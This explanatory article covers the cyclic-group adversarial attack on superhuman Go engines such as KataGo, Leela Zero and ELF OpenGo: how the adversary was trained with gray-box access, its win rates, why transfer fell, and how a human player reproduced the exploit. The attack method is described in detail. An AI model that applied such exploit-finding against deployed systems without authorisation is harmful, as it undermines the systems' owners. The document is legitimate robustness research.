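# How the cyclic-group attack on KataGo carried over to other superhuman Go engines

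## Go, its self-taught engines and the attack on KataGo

The cyclic-group attack beats Go programs that play far better than any human. The attacker gets the program to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Until shortly before the capture, the program estimates that it is almost certain to win, and it passes up many chances to save the stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues described the attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), after training a program specifically against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays like a beginner by ordinary standards. The same attack later worked on engines built and trained separately by other people, and human players have learned to carry it out themselves.

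### The rules the attack turns on

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and Black goes first. Stones never move, but they can be captured and removed. The game ends when both players pass in a row. A player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround, and White receives a few extra points, called *komi*, to make up for moving second (6.5 in the matches Wang and colleagues ran).

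Stones of one colour that connect along the lines of the board form a *group*; diagonal contact does not count. An empty point next to a group is a *liberty*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it, removing all its stones from the board at once. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

A group is permanently safe once it has two *eyes*, which are separate empty pockets inside it. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone played into one while the other is open has no liberties and captures nothing. Players call a group dead if it cannot make two eyes or connect to a group that has them. They usually leave dead stones on the board because capturing them would waste moves. The attack depends on an exception, which arises when the stones surrounding a dead group also lack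 two eyes. Each side can then try to fill the other's liberties first, and the number of liberties on each side normally decides who gets captured.

A *cyclic group* is a group that forms a closed loop around stones of the other colour. In the sketch below, X is Black, O is White, dots are empty points, and *a* marks an empty point of interest.

```
. . . . . . . . .
. . O O O O O . .
. O X X X X X O .
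. O X O O O X O .
. O X O O O X O .
. O X O O a X O .
. O X X X X X O .
. . O O O O O . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The sixteen black stones form a ring around eight white ones, and more white stones surround the ring. The ring and the eight stones inside it are both in atari, because the only empty point next to either group is *a*. White can capture the entire ring by playing there. If Black plays there first, the eight white stones are captured and the ring has liberties again. Even a beginner will play at *a* with either colour. In real games the rings are larger and irregular, and the decisive mistake comes several moves before the capture.

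The *ko* rule also comes up in these games. When a player captures a single stone, the opponent could sometimes recapture at once and restore the previous position, and the two could repeat this forever. The rule forbids the immediate recapture, so the opponent must first play elsewhere, preferably making a threat that the player has to answer.

Go players are ranked in kyu and dan. Amateurs start at around 30 kyu, count down to 1 kyu as they improve, and then move up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9. A weaker player can receive *handicap stones*, which are extra stones placed on the board before play begins. Between amateurs, one stone roughly makes up for a difference of one rank. The usual maximum is nine stones, which is a huge advantage.

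### How an AlphaZero-style engine plays and learns

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal Go positions at about 10<sup>170</sup>, with roughly 250 possible moves per turn, far too many for brute-force search to cover. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo overcame this with neural networks that were trained on 30 million positions from human games and then improved through self-play, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its successor a year later, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other board games with the next program, AlphaZero, which gave the method its name.

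The core of such an engine is a network that takes a board position and returns two main predictions. The *policy output* gives each legal move a probability, as a first guess at what to play. The *value output* estimates the chance of winning from that position. AlphaGo Zero and its descendants use a *convolutional* network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to arrive from a distant corner. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added layers to KataGo that compute averages and maxima over the whole board and feed them back to every point.

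An engine can play straight from its policy output, and a well-trained one is already strong that way. Normally it searches first. The search grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each pass, or playout, starts at the current position and walks down the tree; at every fork it takes the move with the highest score

$$Q + k\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n}$$

Here *Q* is the average of the values found so far in the positions below the move, and *p* is the move's probability in the policy output. *T* is the number of playouts that have continued past the current position, and *n* is the number of those that took the move. The constant *k* is 1.1 in KataGo. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second adds a bonus for moves with a high policy probability and few playouts. After 1,600 playouts from a position, an untried move with a policy probability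 of 1% gets a bonus of 0.44, while a move with 60% that has already had 1,000 playouts gets less than 0.03. When a playout reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages above it. At the end the engine favours the move that received the most playouts. The number of positions it examines before each move is its number of *visits*, which ELF OpenGo calls rollouts.

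Training uses the same search. In *self-play* the engine plays both sides of a game and records, for each position, how the playouts divided among the moves and who eventually won. The network then learns to predict both. In simplified notation, the quantity that Wu has training minimise is

$$-\alpha \log q \;-\; \sum_m s_m \log p_m \;+\; \beta\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

In the first term, *q* is the probability that the value output gave to the actual result, and the term shrinks as *q* grows. The sum runs over the possible moves *m*, where *s* is the share of the playouts that each move received and *p* is, as before, its probability in the policy output. The last term keeps the network's weights *w* small, and *α* and *β* are constants. Search usually improves on the raw policy, so a policy that learns to imitate the search gets better, and the next round of search starts from better guesses.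 Repeating this loop takes the network from random play to superhuman strength. Some random noise in the policy at the start of each search keeps the engine trying unexpected moves. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. These predictions are not used to choose moves, but they give the network far more to learn from in each game than the win or loss alone.

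Three open engines built on this recipe matter most for the attack:

- KataGo, which Wu released in 2019, uses a long list of refinements to reach the strength of its predecessors at about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computing cost, and volunteers have continued its training since.
- Leela Zero is a community effort whose documentation, *Leela Zero*, describes it as a fairly faithful reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, trained on computing time that volunteers donated.
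- ELF OpenGo is Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, which Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, presented after a training run on about 2,000 graphics processors.

### What "superhuman" rests on

The best direct evidence comes from ELF OpenGo. Facebook (2019) reported that a prototype of the engine won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. According to the project page, Facebook's *ELF OpenGo*, the engine ran on a single graphics processor while the humans had unlimited time to think. Wang and colleagues give the opponents' world rankings as 3, 5, 23 and 30, and note that 20 wins out of 20 establish with 95% confidence only that the true win rate is above about 83%.

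Wang and colleagues had to estimate KataGo's strength indirectly, using Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven. The top human stood at 3,845. They assumed that ELF OpenGo's prototype, at the 80,000 rollouts per move it used against professionals, would beat that player at least 90% of the time, which puts it at 4,245 or more. They added 150 points for ELF OpenGo's final version and noted that the best network in Wu's paper was slightly stronger. They then measured how that network compared with *Latest*, their name for the KataGo network they meant to attack, which was KataGo's strongest at the time of their main experiments in 2022. They estimated that *Latest* without any search rates about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. Eight playouts per move bring it into the world's top 500, and somewhere beyond 128 it passes the best humans.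 At 512 it would stand near 4,500, more than 600 points above the top human.

Some steps in this calculation are rough. Facebook reported that the final ELF OpenGo beat the prototype 60% of the time, which by the standard formula is worth about 70 points, not 150. The calculation also assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by a predictable margin. That is a reasonable assumption for engines that all play ordinary Go, but the attack shows how badly it can fail for an opponent that does not. So 128 visits is only an approximate threshold. But most of the important games below took place at 4,096 visits or more, where an error of even several hundred points would not matter.

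### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues' program, the *adversary*, placed stones and passed like any other player. It also had gray-box access to the engine it attacked, the *victim*: it could feed any position into the victim's network and read the outputs, but it could not read the network's weights. The victim was frozen throughout, so it could not learn from its defeats. Anyone who downloads or buys a Go engine and experiments on a private copy is in the same situation.

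The adversary is trained by AlphaZero's method with some changes. It plays against the victim instead of itself, and it learns only from positions where it is to move, since it has no reason to imitate the victim. Its search also changes, because an ordinary engine assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way it does, which would be a serious mistake here. When the adversary's search reaches a position with the victim to move, it samples a reply from the policy output of the victim's own network. At the adversary's turns, it uses the adversary's network and the usual formula. This models the victim exactly if the victim plays without search. If the victim does search, the model underestimates its play, because it omits the corrections that search would make. A more accurate version runs a complete victim search at every position where the victim is to move. This takes an enormous amount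 of computation, and the researchers used it only for comparisons.

The adversary's network began with random weights, because starting from a copy of KataGo's would have broken the rule on access and might have produced just another strong Go player. The network was also small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in Latest. A random network loses every game against a strong engine and can learn little from losses alone. KataGo's extra predictions helped because a lost game still contains information about the score and about who owned which points.

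The other remedy was a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish the networks from its whole training history, and the adversary started against an early, weak one that played without search. Each time it won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger network, until it reached Latest. The victim's search then increased from 2 visits to 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games before each further increase. The curriculum had 28 stages.

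The first successful attack came from an earlier training run, which produced a program that beat Latest without search in 99.9% of games. It did so by inducing Latest to pass, and so end the game, while Latest was behind on the score. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that forbids the victim to pass while passing could still affect the result, and repeated the training against KataGo with the rule in place. This second run produced the original adversary, which uses the cyclic attack.

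The adversary learned to attack cyclic groups during training, without being told to look for them. An expert player on the team reviewed sampled games from different stages of training and found that the early wins followed no pattern a human could describe. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was luring victims into building one big group with few liberties and surrounding it with kos and single stones in atari. Only some of these groups were cyclic, and the attack rarely worked on Latest at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, cyclic groups dominated. The adversary didn't win consistently against deep search until near 500 million steps, when it had begun to set traps that closed earlier, more moves before the capture.

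The adversary's full training run used 2,223 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day's work by a single Nvidia V100 processor). Wang and colleagues estimate that training Latest took at least 15,881, so the attack used at most about 14% as much compute. Most of the attack's compute went to running the victim's deep searches in the last stages. The adversary needed about a million games, compared with 57 million for Latest. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, won 94% of its games against the defended Latest at 4,096 visits. An attacker with a modest budget still could not repeat this at home, but the attack takes much less compute than building a better Go engine by KataGo's own method.

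### The attack in one game

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a plan in which the adversary forms an inside group, the victim surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds the victim. Wang and colleagues annotated a typical game in detail. The adversary plays White against Latest with the rule against passing, which uses 1,600 visits per move, well above the estimated threshold for superhuman play.

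By move 9, White has made several poor, non-standard moves and Black is already ahead. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passes 90% before move 10, and a strong human player would agree with that estimate.

At move 20 White starts to build a small, compact group in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement these stones are dead. Elsewhere White plays low, mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, and leaves Black a vast sphere of influence in the centre. The annotators suspect that this helps White later, because an engine so strong in an area tends to leave moves there unanswered.

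At move 74, White brings the dead stones back into play as the inner half of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, it gradually surrounds Black's stones in the top left. Meanwhile, Black connects its stones into a loop around the white group. The loop is cut off from the rest of Black's position and does not have two eyes.

Until White played move 189, Black could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The annotators write that any human of KataGo's usual level would find the rescue trivially, and that someone with a few months' experience might find it too. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 it had no defence. The game went on for another 109 moves without any prospect of recovery.

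In these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the ring is captured. Sometimes the estimate swings wildly before settling on a loss. In one game the researchers plotted, this happened during a ko fight. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less confident.

### How often it works

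Most of the training took place against KataGo with the rule against passing, so Wang and colleagues checked that the attack did not depend on some side effect of that rule. It does not. Against Latest as released, the original adversary, at 600 visits per move, won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits; against the defended version it won 1,007 of 1,052. They also gave the undefended Latest far more time to search than anyone normally would:

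| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate behind the 72% could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also ran its largest searches on 1,024 parallel threads, which makes a search of a given size somewhat weaker. Neither point changes the main finding that KataGo lost most of its games even with ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

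Several checks tie the wins to the ring rather than to odd play in general. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that play strangely on purpose, for instance by filling the edge of the board at random or mirroring the opponent's moves, and none had any real success against the defended Latest. The original adversary builds rings only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, and those are also the boards on which it wins. In all ten of its losses that the researchers examined, it had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but did not, in some cases because it modelled its victim as playing without search, and that model did not predict KataGo's defence. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, usually with moves that a player with a big lead might make anyway, so it is hard to tell whether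 it had detected the danger.

The adversary plays very badly against opponents without this weakness. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it as both Black and White. The team then put it on KGS, an online Go server, where anyone could play it for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu.

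## The attack program against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The adversary trained only against KataGo, so its wins could have depended on a quirk of KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues tested this by running the finished program against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training, a method called *zero-shot transfer*. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The researchers took these results as evidence that all three engines share a weakness, while at least one early reader took the low win rates to mean that the attack works only on KataGo. The researchers have the better case, although their program transfers poorly.

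### The matches

Both engines played at strong settings. Leela Zero used its final network, which the project released in February 2021, with no time limit and up to 40,000 visits per move. ELF OpenGo used its final network with 80,000 rollouts per move, the same number its weaker prototype used when it won 20 games against professionals. The researchers turned off resignation for both engines. The adversary was the fully trained version from the KataGo experiments, playing with its usual 600 visits.

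The researchers also played both engines against Latest at 128 visits, roughly where they estimate KataGo overtakes the best humans. Each engine won a majority of those games. This result adds little to ELF OpenGo's record against professionals, but it is the main evidence that Leela Zero is superhuman. That evidence is indirect, because the 128-visit threshold is only a rough estimate.

The adversary could not query either engine's network as it had queried KataGo's, so its search still predicted KataGo's moves. The engines' actual replies repeatedly differed from those predictions.

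| Engine | Games won by the adversary | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero, up to 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | 2.7% to 11.6% |
| ELF OpenGo, 80,000 rollouts | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | 1.2% to 8.0% |

The Clopper-Pearson method gives the intervals from the win counts. It suits small numbers of wins because it uses exact binomial probabilities. For Leela Zero, the lower limit is the win rate at which 8 or more wins in 132 games would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 8 or fewer would be equally unlikely. The method treats the games as independent, so the intervals would be too narrow if an engine tended to repeat the same game.

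The attack's true win rate against either engine is therefore unlikely to be below 1% or much above 10%. The attack clearly lost most of its effectiveness when transferred from KataGo. The counts are too small to show whether either engine is more vulnerable than the other, since the gap between 6.1% and 3.5% is only about one standard error.

### What a few wins in a hundred are worth

Even the best human players almost never beat engines at this level, so a few wins call for an explanation. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, illustrated this in the discussion under an online essay, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, by asking how highly a human would rate if they won 3.5% of their games against the world's top player.

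On the Elo scale, a player who wins a fraction *p* of games against an opponent stands below that opponent by

$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Five wins and 137 losses correspond to a rating gap of 400 log<sub>10</sub>(137/5), or about 575 points. The top human rating when Wang wrote was 3,828, so the player in his comparison would be rated about 3,250, which he placed within the world's top 250. At a win rate of 1.2%, the bottom of the interval, the gap grows to 766 points and the rating falls to about 3,060, which is still around the world's top 500.

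The comparison is deliberately cautious in rating ELF OpenGo no higher than the best human. Wang and colleagues estimate the engine's rating at 4,395 or more with these settings. Against an opponent with that rating, a 3.5% win rate implies a rating of about 3,820, about the same as the top human's. Their estimate makes a generous allowance for the final network's advantage over the prototype, but correcting for this takes off only about 80 points, which makes little difference.

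None of this shows that the adversary does better against ELF OpenGo than a top professional would. Professionals lost all 20 of their games to the prototype, but a player with a true win rate of 3.5% would also lose 20 in a row about half the time. The argument for a weakness in the engine depends instead on how badly the adversary plays against everyone who lacks that weakness.

### How weak the adversary is

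Tony Wang, the novice on the team who beat the adversary, won by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White, according to *Human games*, a page of game records from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team work. The adversary's rank on KGS was about 17 kyu, which is also a beginner's level. Adam Gleave, who led the project, told Scientific American that the team's adversaries were "still pretty weak" and that the researchers had beaten them fairly easily.

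A rough calculation shows how far this is from the results against the engines. The European Go Federation rates players on its own scale, on which a player with rating *A* beats a player with rating *B* with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{3300-A}{3300-B}\right)^{7}}$$

Wang and colleagues use this formula elsewhere in their paper to compare engines with humans. A 17-kyu player is rated about 400 on this scale, and the top European professional was rated 2,830. Under the formula, the 17-kyu player would win about one in 340,000 games against the professional. This estimate is imprecise across such a wide gap, and KGS ranks do not match European ones exactly. But even if the formula is wrong by a factor of a thousand, ordinary skill cannot account for the adversary's 13 wins in 274 games against engines stronger than that professional.

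FAR AI acknowledges that the adversary may have played below its best against humans, because its search predicted their moves as though they were Latest playing without search. This makes the comparison with its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo fairer, because its search made the same wrong assumption about those opponents. Under these conditions, it lost to a novice and beat the superhuman engines in about one game in twenty.

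The researchers also tried simple odd-playing programs on KataGo. A few hundred games between those programs and Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would have shown whether any sufficiently strange play beats these engines now and then. The program that fills the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against Latest when Latest had neither search nor the rule against passing. But none of the programs worked well once Latest had even 4 visits per move. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had tens of thousands, so strangeness alone is unlikely to beat them 5% of the time.

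### How the winning games ended

Wang wrote in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the adversary used the cyclic attack in the games it won against both engines. Wins by some other route, such as tricking an engine into passing, would have shown nothing about cyclic groups.

The published scores fit this. FAR AI's *Transfer* lists two of the wins against Leela Zero, one by 354.5 points as Black and one by 367.5 as White. A full-size board has 361 points and komi was 6.5, so these are the largest margins possible for each color, and the adversary owned the entire board at the end of both games. The passing trick cannot produce that result, because it ends the game while the victim's living stones are still on the board and count toward its score. A series of small mistakes in a close game cannot produce it either.

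The adversary probably made a huge capture, after which Leela Zero's play collapsed. Leela Zero could not resign, and an engine trained only to win has little reason to prefer one losing move over another. The two games ran to 625 and 778 moves. The adversary's six losses on the same page lasted between 226 and 335 moves, with margins of 21.5 to 52.5 points. The games were deliberately selected to favour the adversary's wins, so they do not show what a typical game looks like.

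The scores cannot show that the captured stones formed a ring. That claim depends on the researchers' reading of the games, which anyone who plays Go can check against the records. Accepting it requires little trust, since they had watched the same program capture rings of KataGo's stones in game after game.

### Why the win rate fell from 97%

Playing strength probably does not explain why the adversary wins less often against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo than against Latest. Wang and colleagues estimate that ELF OpenGo at 80,000 rollouts is about 100 Elo points weaker than Latest at 512 visits. The adversary won 97% of its games against Latest at 4,096 visits, which is stronger still. Deeper search does not explain the drop either, because the adversary still won 82% against Latest at a million visits.

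Whenever the adversary looked ahead, it assumed that its opponent would reply as KataGo would, even when it was playing Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. Wrong predictions can ruin a winning position. This happened in some of the adversary's losses to KataGo, when it put off capturing a ring because it did not expect the victim to defend.

The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and the team's Go expert found that it had held a winning position in five of the nine. The researchers went back to the last winning position in each of those five games and let the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well as its network. With enough simulated search, it found a correct move in all five. Ten simulated visits were enough in one position, but another needed 100,000.

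The team's earlier attack, which tricks KataGo into passing, suggests how large the effect can be. With the same network, that program won 15% of its games against Latest at 8 visits when it modelled KataGo without search and 88% when it modelled the search too. A poor model of the opponent can evidently eliminate most of an attack's wins, though this attack was more fragile than the cyclic one. Wang doubted that a correct model would help much against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. He said the team had kept KataGo in the search because replacing it would have taken a lot of software engineering.

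The adversary's network also learned only from games against KataGo networks, so it had no reason to guard against replies that KataGo never makes. A plan with ten possible refutations works against a victim that never plays any of them. Another engine may also fail to see the danger but still play one of the ten by accident, for instance because it settles a different corner first.

Adversarial programs are closely fitted to their victims, as later training of the adversary shows. After KataGo's developers had trained newer networks on cyclic positions, the researchers trained the adversary further to beat one of them. The retrained version won 47% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits, but its win rate against Latest, which had not changed, fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. Both versions use rings, and a change in how the program builds and attacks them was enough to cause this drop.

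David Wu, KataGo's creator, raised the possibility in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that some engines might be harder to attack because of their style. An engine that happens to prefer moves that make large loops harder to form would give the adversary fewer chances, even if it misjudged the loops that did form. Wu had tested positions by hand and found that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudge loops as KataGo does, so he did not think they were detecting the danger. He suspected that style mattered less than the fact that the adversary had trained against KataGo and not against them.

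### Transfer between KataGo's own networks

KataGo's older networks provide a test of these explanations. They come from the same training run as Latest, so if the attack fades even between them, a large drop on Leela Zero need not mean that Leela Zero has any special protection. Wang and colleagues followed the adversary's results against three networks, playing without search and with the rule against premature passing:

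- cp39, an early network with 6 blocks of layers
- cp127, a network with 20 blocks from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training
- Latest, with 40 blocks

The adversary lost much of its ability to beat cp39 as it trained against later networks. Early in training, it beat cp39 by methods that largely failed against cp127 and Latest. Later versions that beat Latest also did well against cp127, but not against cp39. The adversary had trained against both older networks, since cp39 was the first in its curriculum and cp127 the sixth.

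A second comparison used separate adversaries, some trained against Latest and others against cp127. Each won more often against the network it had trained against, at every level of search the researchers tested, so adversaries trained against Latest won less often against cp127 even though cp127 is the weaker player. The earlier passing attack showed the same pattern. For much of its training it won more than 90% of its games against both networks, but its win rate against cp127 eventually fell to about 22% while its win rate against Latest stayed near 100%.

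The researchers concluded that each checkpoint has its own vulnerabilities, and the human review of the games suggests a more specific reason for the failure against cp39. The adversary's attack on one big group, which came before the cyclic attack in training, gives away most of the board, so the victim's evaluation shows a big lead. The Go expert noticed that cp39 tends to play defensive moves when it is far ahead, many of them unnecessary. It captures stray stones it could safely leave alone, and some of those captures happen to save the big group.

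The expert compared this to human beginners, who defend everywhere because they cannot tell where a defence is needed. In his judgement, cp39 did not understand the threat any better than Latest did, and it still lost a fair number of games to the same trap. If he is right, a network can escape the attack most of the time without understanding it. This is a hypothesis based on a small sample of games (five per victim at each stage of training), but it describes how an engine's style could lower the attack's win rate. Nobody appears to have examined the Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo games in the same way to see how those engines escaped.

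The checkpoint results also limit how much of the drop the faulty search model can explain. Against a KataGo network, the adversary's search can query the network it is playing. FAR AI cites the poor transfer between checkpoints as a reason to think that an accurate model of a human opponent would not have made the adversary win against humans. That argument works only if the adversary had the right model for each checkpoint and still did badly. If so, a correct model of Leela Zero would probably have raised the 6.1% win rate, perhaps by a lot, but not to near 97%. The largest cause looks like the adversary's training against one family of networks, and the other engines' styles would then determine how often its habits happen to work against them.

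### The dispute over whether the attack transfers

When the results first circulated, one commenter under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argued that the cyclic attack "doesn't work against other engines". The commenter pointed out that the adversary did not transfer very well to Leela Zero, so the problem seemed specific to one program.

Wang replied with the win rates and the Elo comparison. He added that the adversary won through cyclic attacks and that a human teammate had beaten Leela Zero with the same method. He also pointed to a video in which two Chinese engines, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudge cyclic positions. The commenter thanked him for explaining why a 3.5% win rate was significant and retracted the objection, writing that nearly all the top Go programs seemed to have the weakness.

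The retraction claims more than the adversary's games alone could justify. Those games show that two engines can each lose to the attack, but not how often either would misjudge a ring, because in most games it is unclear whether a ring ever formed. The human win and the positions in the video persuaded the commenter to generalise. Likewise, FAR AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) names ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt as engines with a similar blind spot, but the adversary's matches can support that for only the first two.

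The objection was partly right, because the adversary is mostly specialized to beat KataGo, and anyone who wanted to beat Leela Zero reliably would need more than the existing program. But the commenter was wrong to infer from this that Leela Zero did not have the weakness. The adversary can fail because the engine detects the threat, or because the adversary is bad at setting up the threat against an unfamiliar opponent. The results from KataGo's own checkpoints make the second explanation very plausible.

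### Training an adversary against the other engines

Repeating the original experiment with Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo as the victim from the start would settle this directly. Wu expected an adversary trained against either engine to win consistently too, but no such result appears to have been published.

The closest result is an attack by a separate team, Timbers and colleagues, on a private copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this team trained its attacker directly against that engine and won 90% of games when the engine played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Estimates of the engine's strength at 800 visits range from around the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human, depending on the method. The result shows that an AlphaZero-style engine other than KataGo can lose most of its games to a program trained to beat it, but not whether Leela Zero or ELF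 OpenGo would lose to rings in particular.

Repeating the experiment would take a lot of computing power and a series of weaker networks to train against. The result might also be hard to interpret, because training reinforces any strategy that wins. Against KataGo, it produced the passing trick before the cyclic-group attack. An adversary trained against Leela Zero might learn to exploit an unrelated flaw without ever using a cyclic group. If it did come to rely on cyclic groups and won nearly every game, that would be strong evidence that the low zero-shot win rates reflect the original adversary's specialisation against KataGo.

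A smaller experiment could test whether faulty predictions were the main obstacle, without any new training. The researchers would keep the existing adversary but use Leela Zero's network instead of KataGo's to predict the opponent's moves during search. If the win rate rose from 6% to, say, 50%, the faulty predictions would have been the main obstacle. If it barely changed, the adversary's habits or Leela Zero's style would be the better explanation.

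## How a human player carries out the attack

The adversary's low win rate against Leela Zero (6.1%) may be due more to its own poor technique than to the engine's resistance to the attack. Games played by Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, help test this. He learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without computer help during play, winning six of nine games against Leela Zero and 14 of 15 against a strong KataGo bot.

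### The player and his preparation

The AI Stories podcast episode *How He Crushed a Superhuman Go-Playing AI 14 Games to 1* introduces Pelrine as a research scientist at FAR AI and a doctoral researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. He was the research team's Go expert and annotated the adversary's typical win over KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go* gives his rank as 6 dan, which is below professional standard but far above most players. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* derives the same rank from American rating records and compares it to an international master in chess.

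Pelrine prepared by studying the adversary's game records, and FAR AI states that he had no other algorithmic assistance. The paper's account of how the attack developed during training draws on about 200 sampled games, though some of that analysis may have come after his matches. Unlike the adversary, which queries KataGo's network for likely replies before every move, Pelrine had to rely on the board and his memory.

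Pelrine told a reporter that the strategy "is not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult", and that an intermediate player could use it. The essay says its readers probably can't. Headlines such as Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* could give the impression that anyone who knows the rules can.

Some evidence supports Pelrine's view. RobertJasiek opened the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* on 18 February 2023, and one reply mentions a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, who had reported a successful attempt two months earlier. But one success doesn't show how often such a player would win. In the discussion under FAR AI's post about the attack, an experienced Go player wrote that most people are far less reliable at it than the adversary because they haven't practised keeping a particular engine from spoiling the setup by accident.

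The adversary program ranks at about 17 kyu, so the attack does not strictly require a strong player. But the program learned how KataGo replies over about a million training games. A person without that practice has to work out more during the game, and playing strength matters a great deal for that.

### The method in stages

Pelrine begins with a small group in an area that the engine is likely to contest, and lets the engine surround it. The essay's recipe calls for a group with just enough space to make two eyes, so that the engine can't save the ring by capturing the stones inside it. The space isn't essential, since the adversary often uses inner stones that any Go player would consider dead, but the surrounding stones must join up into a loop. By move 95 of his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had arranged the position so that filling the gap in the loop was KataGo's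 best move.

He then surrounds the ring from outside. The encirclement can have gaps, and its stones do not need two eyes as long as the ring cannot break out to safety. According to the essay, they can even start as dead stones in the engine's territory. A strong human opponent would attack the gaps, but the engines tend to leave them alone. In one game against the KataGo bot, Pelrine's encirclement was complete by move 141 but full of defects. The bot did not make two eyes inside it or capture key stones, though it could easily have done either.

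The attacker next fills the ring's liberties, and by a normal count often seems certain to lose this race. Suppose the attacker is White, the black ring has eight liberties, the white stones around it have five, the two sides share none, and White moves next. White needs eight moves and Black needs only five, so Black wins easily if it answers each move. But Black gets only seven turns before White's eighth move. If it spends three of them elsewhere, it has made only four of its five moves when White captures the ring. The essay advises attackers to start filling liberties even when the count looks hopeless, because the engine will often play elsewhere. Some of the engine's threats still need an answer, and the attacker has to recognise which ones.

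The attacker also has to make the capture unavoidable before the engine's search can find the danger. Wang and colleagues took 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 25 at ten million visits, and counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves at 1,600 visits and 8.4 at ten million. Newer KataGo networks had begun to judge rings better when the capture was close, but KataGo's creator David Wu wrote in the forum thread that he thought a player could probably still beat them by making the outcome inevitable much earlier.

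Throughout the game, the attacker must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win. In a conference talk, Wang and colleagues say Pelrine was about 50 points behind after roughly a hundred moves of his win over KataGo. Under the scoring used here, each point that passes from Black to White changes the difference by two. If the rest of the board stayed the same, a capture that gained him 26 points from his opponent would be just enough to overcome a deficit of 50. A large ring can easily be worth that much.

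### The game against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits

Pelrine played White, and Leela Zero was allowed more than twice as much search as in its games against the adversary. By move 61, he had an inner group near the top of the board, right of centre, that Leela Zero could form a ring around.

After move 95, Pelrine could have safely connected his stones, but he chose a riskier attempt to close the encirclement. This would have been hard to justify against a strong human, because an opponent who saw the threat would immediately attack the weakness he had left. He was relying on Leela Zero to underestimate the danger to its own stones.

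At move 156 the encirclement was in place, but Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the white groups around it. It failed to do so in time. By move 199 Pelrine had captured the ring, and Leela Zero resigned.

The KataGo game went much the same way. Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210, when its stones in that part of the board had not yet been captured but could no longer escape.

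### Results and sample sizes

On KGS, Pelrine played JBXKata005, a bot that runs a customised version of KataGo and had no connection with the research team. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot available on the server at the time. The intervals below use the same method as those for the adversary's matches.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | one published win | none |
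| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | one published win | none |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 6 of 9 (67%) | 30% to 93% |
| JBXKata005 | even games on KGS | 14 of 15 (93%) | 68% to 99.8% |
| JBXKata005 | handicaps of 3, 5 and 9 stones | won at each handicap | none |

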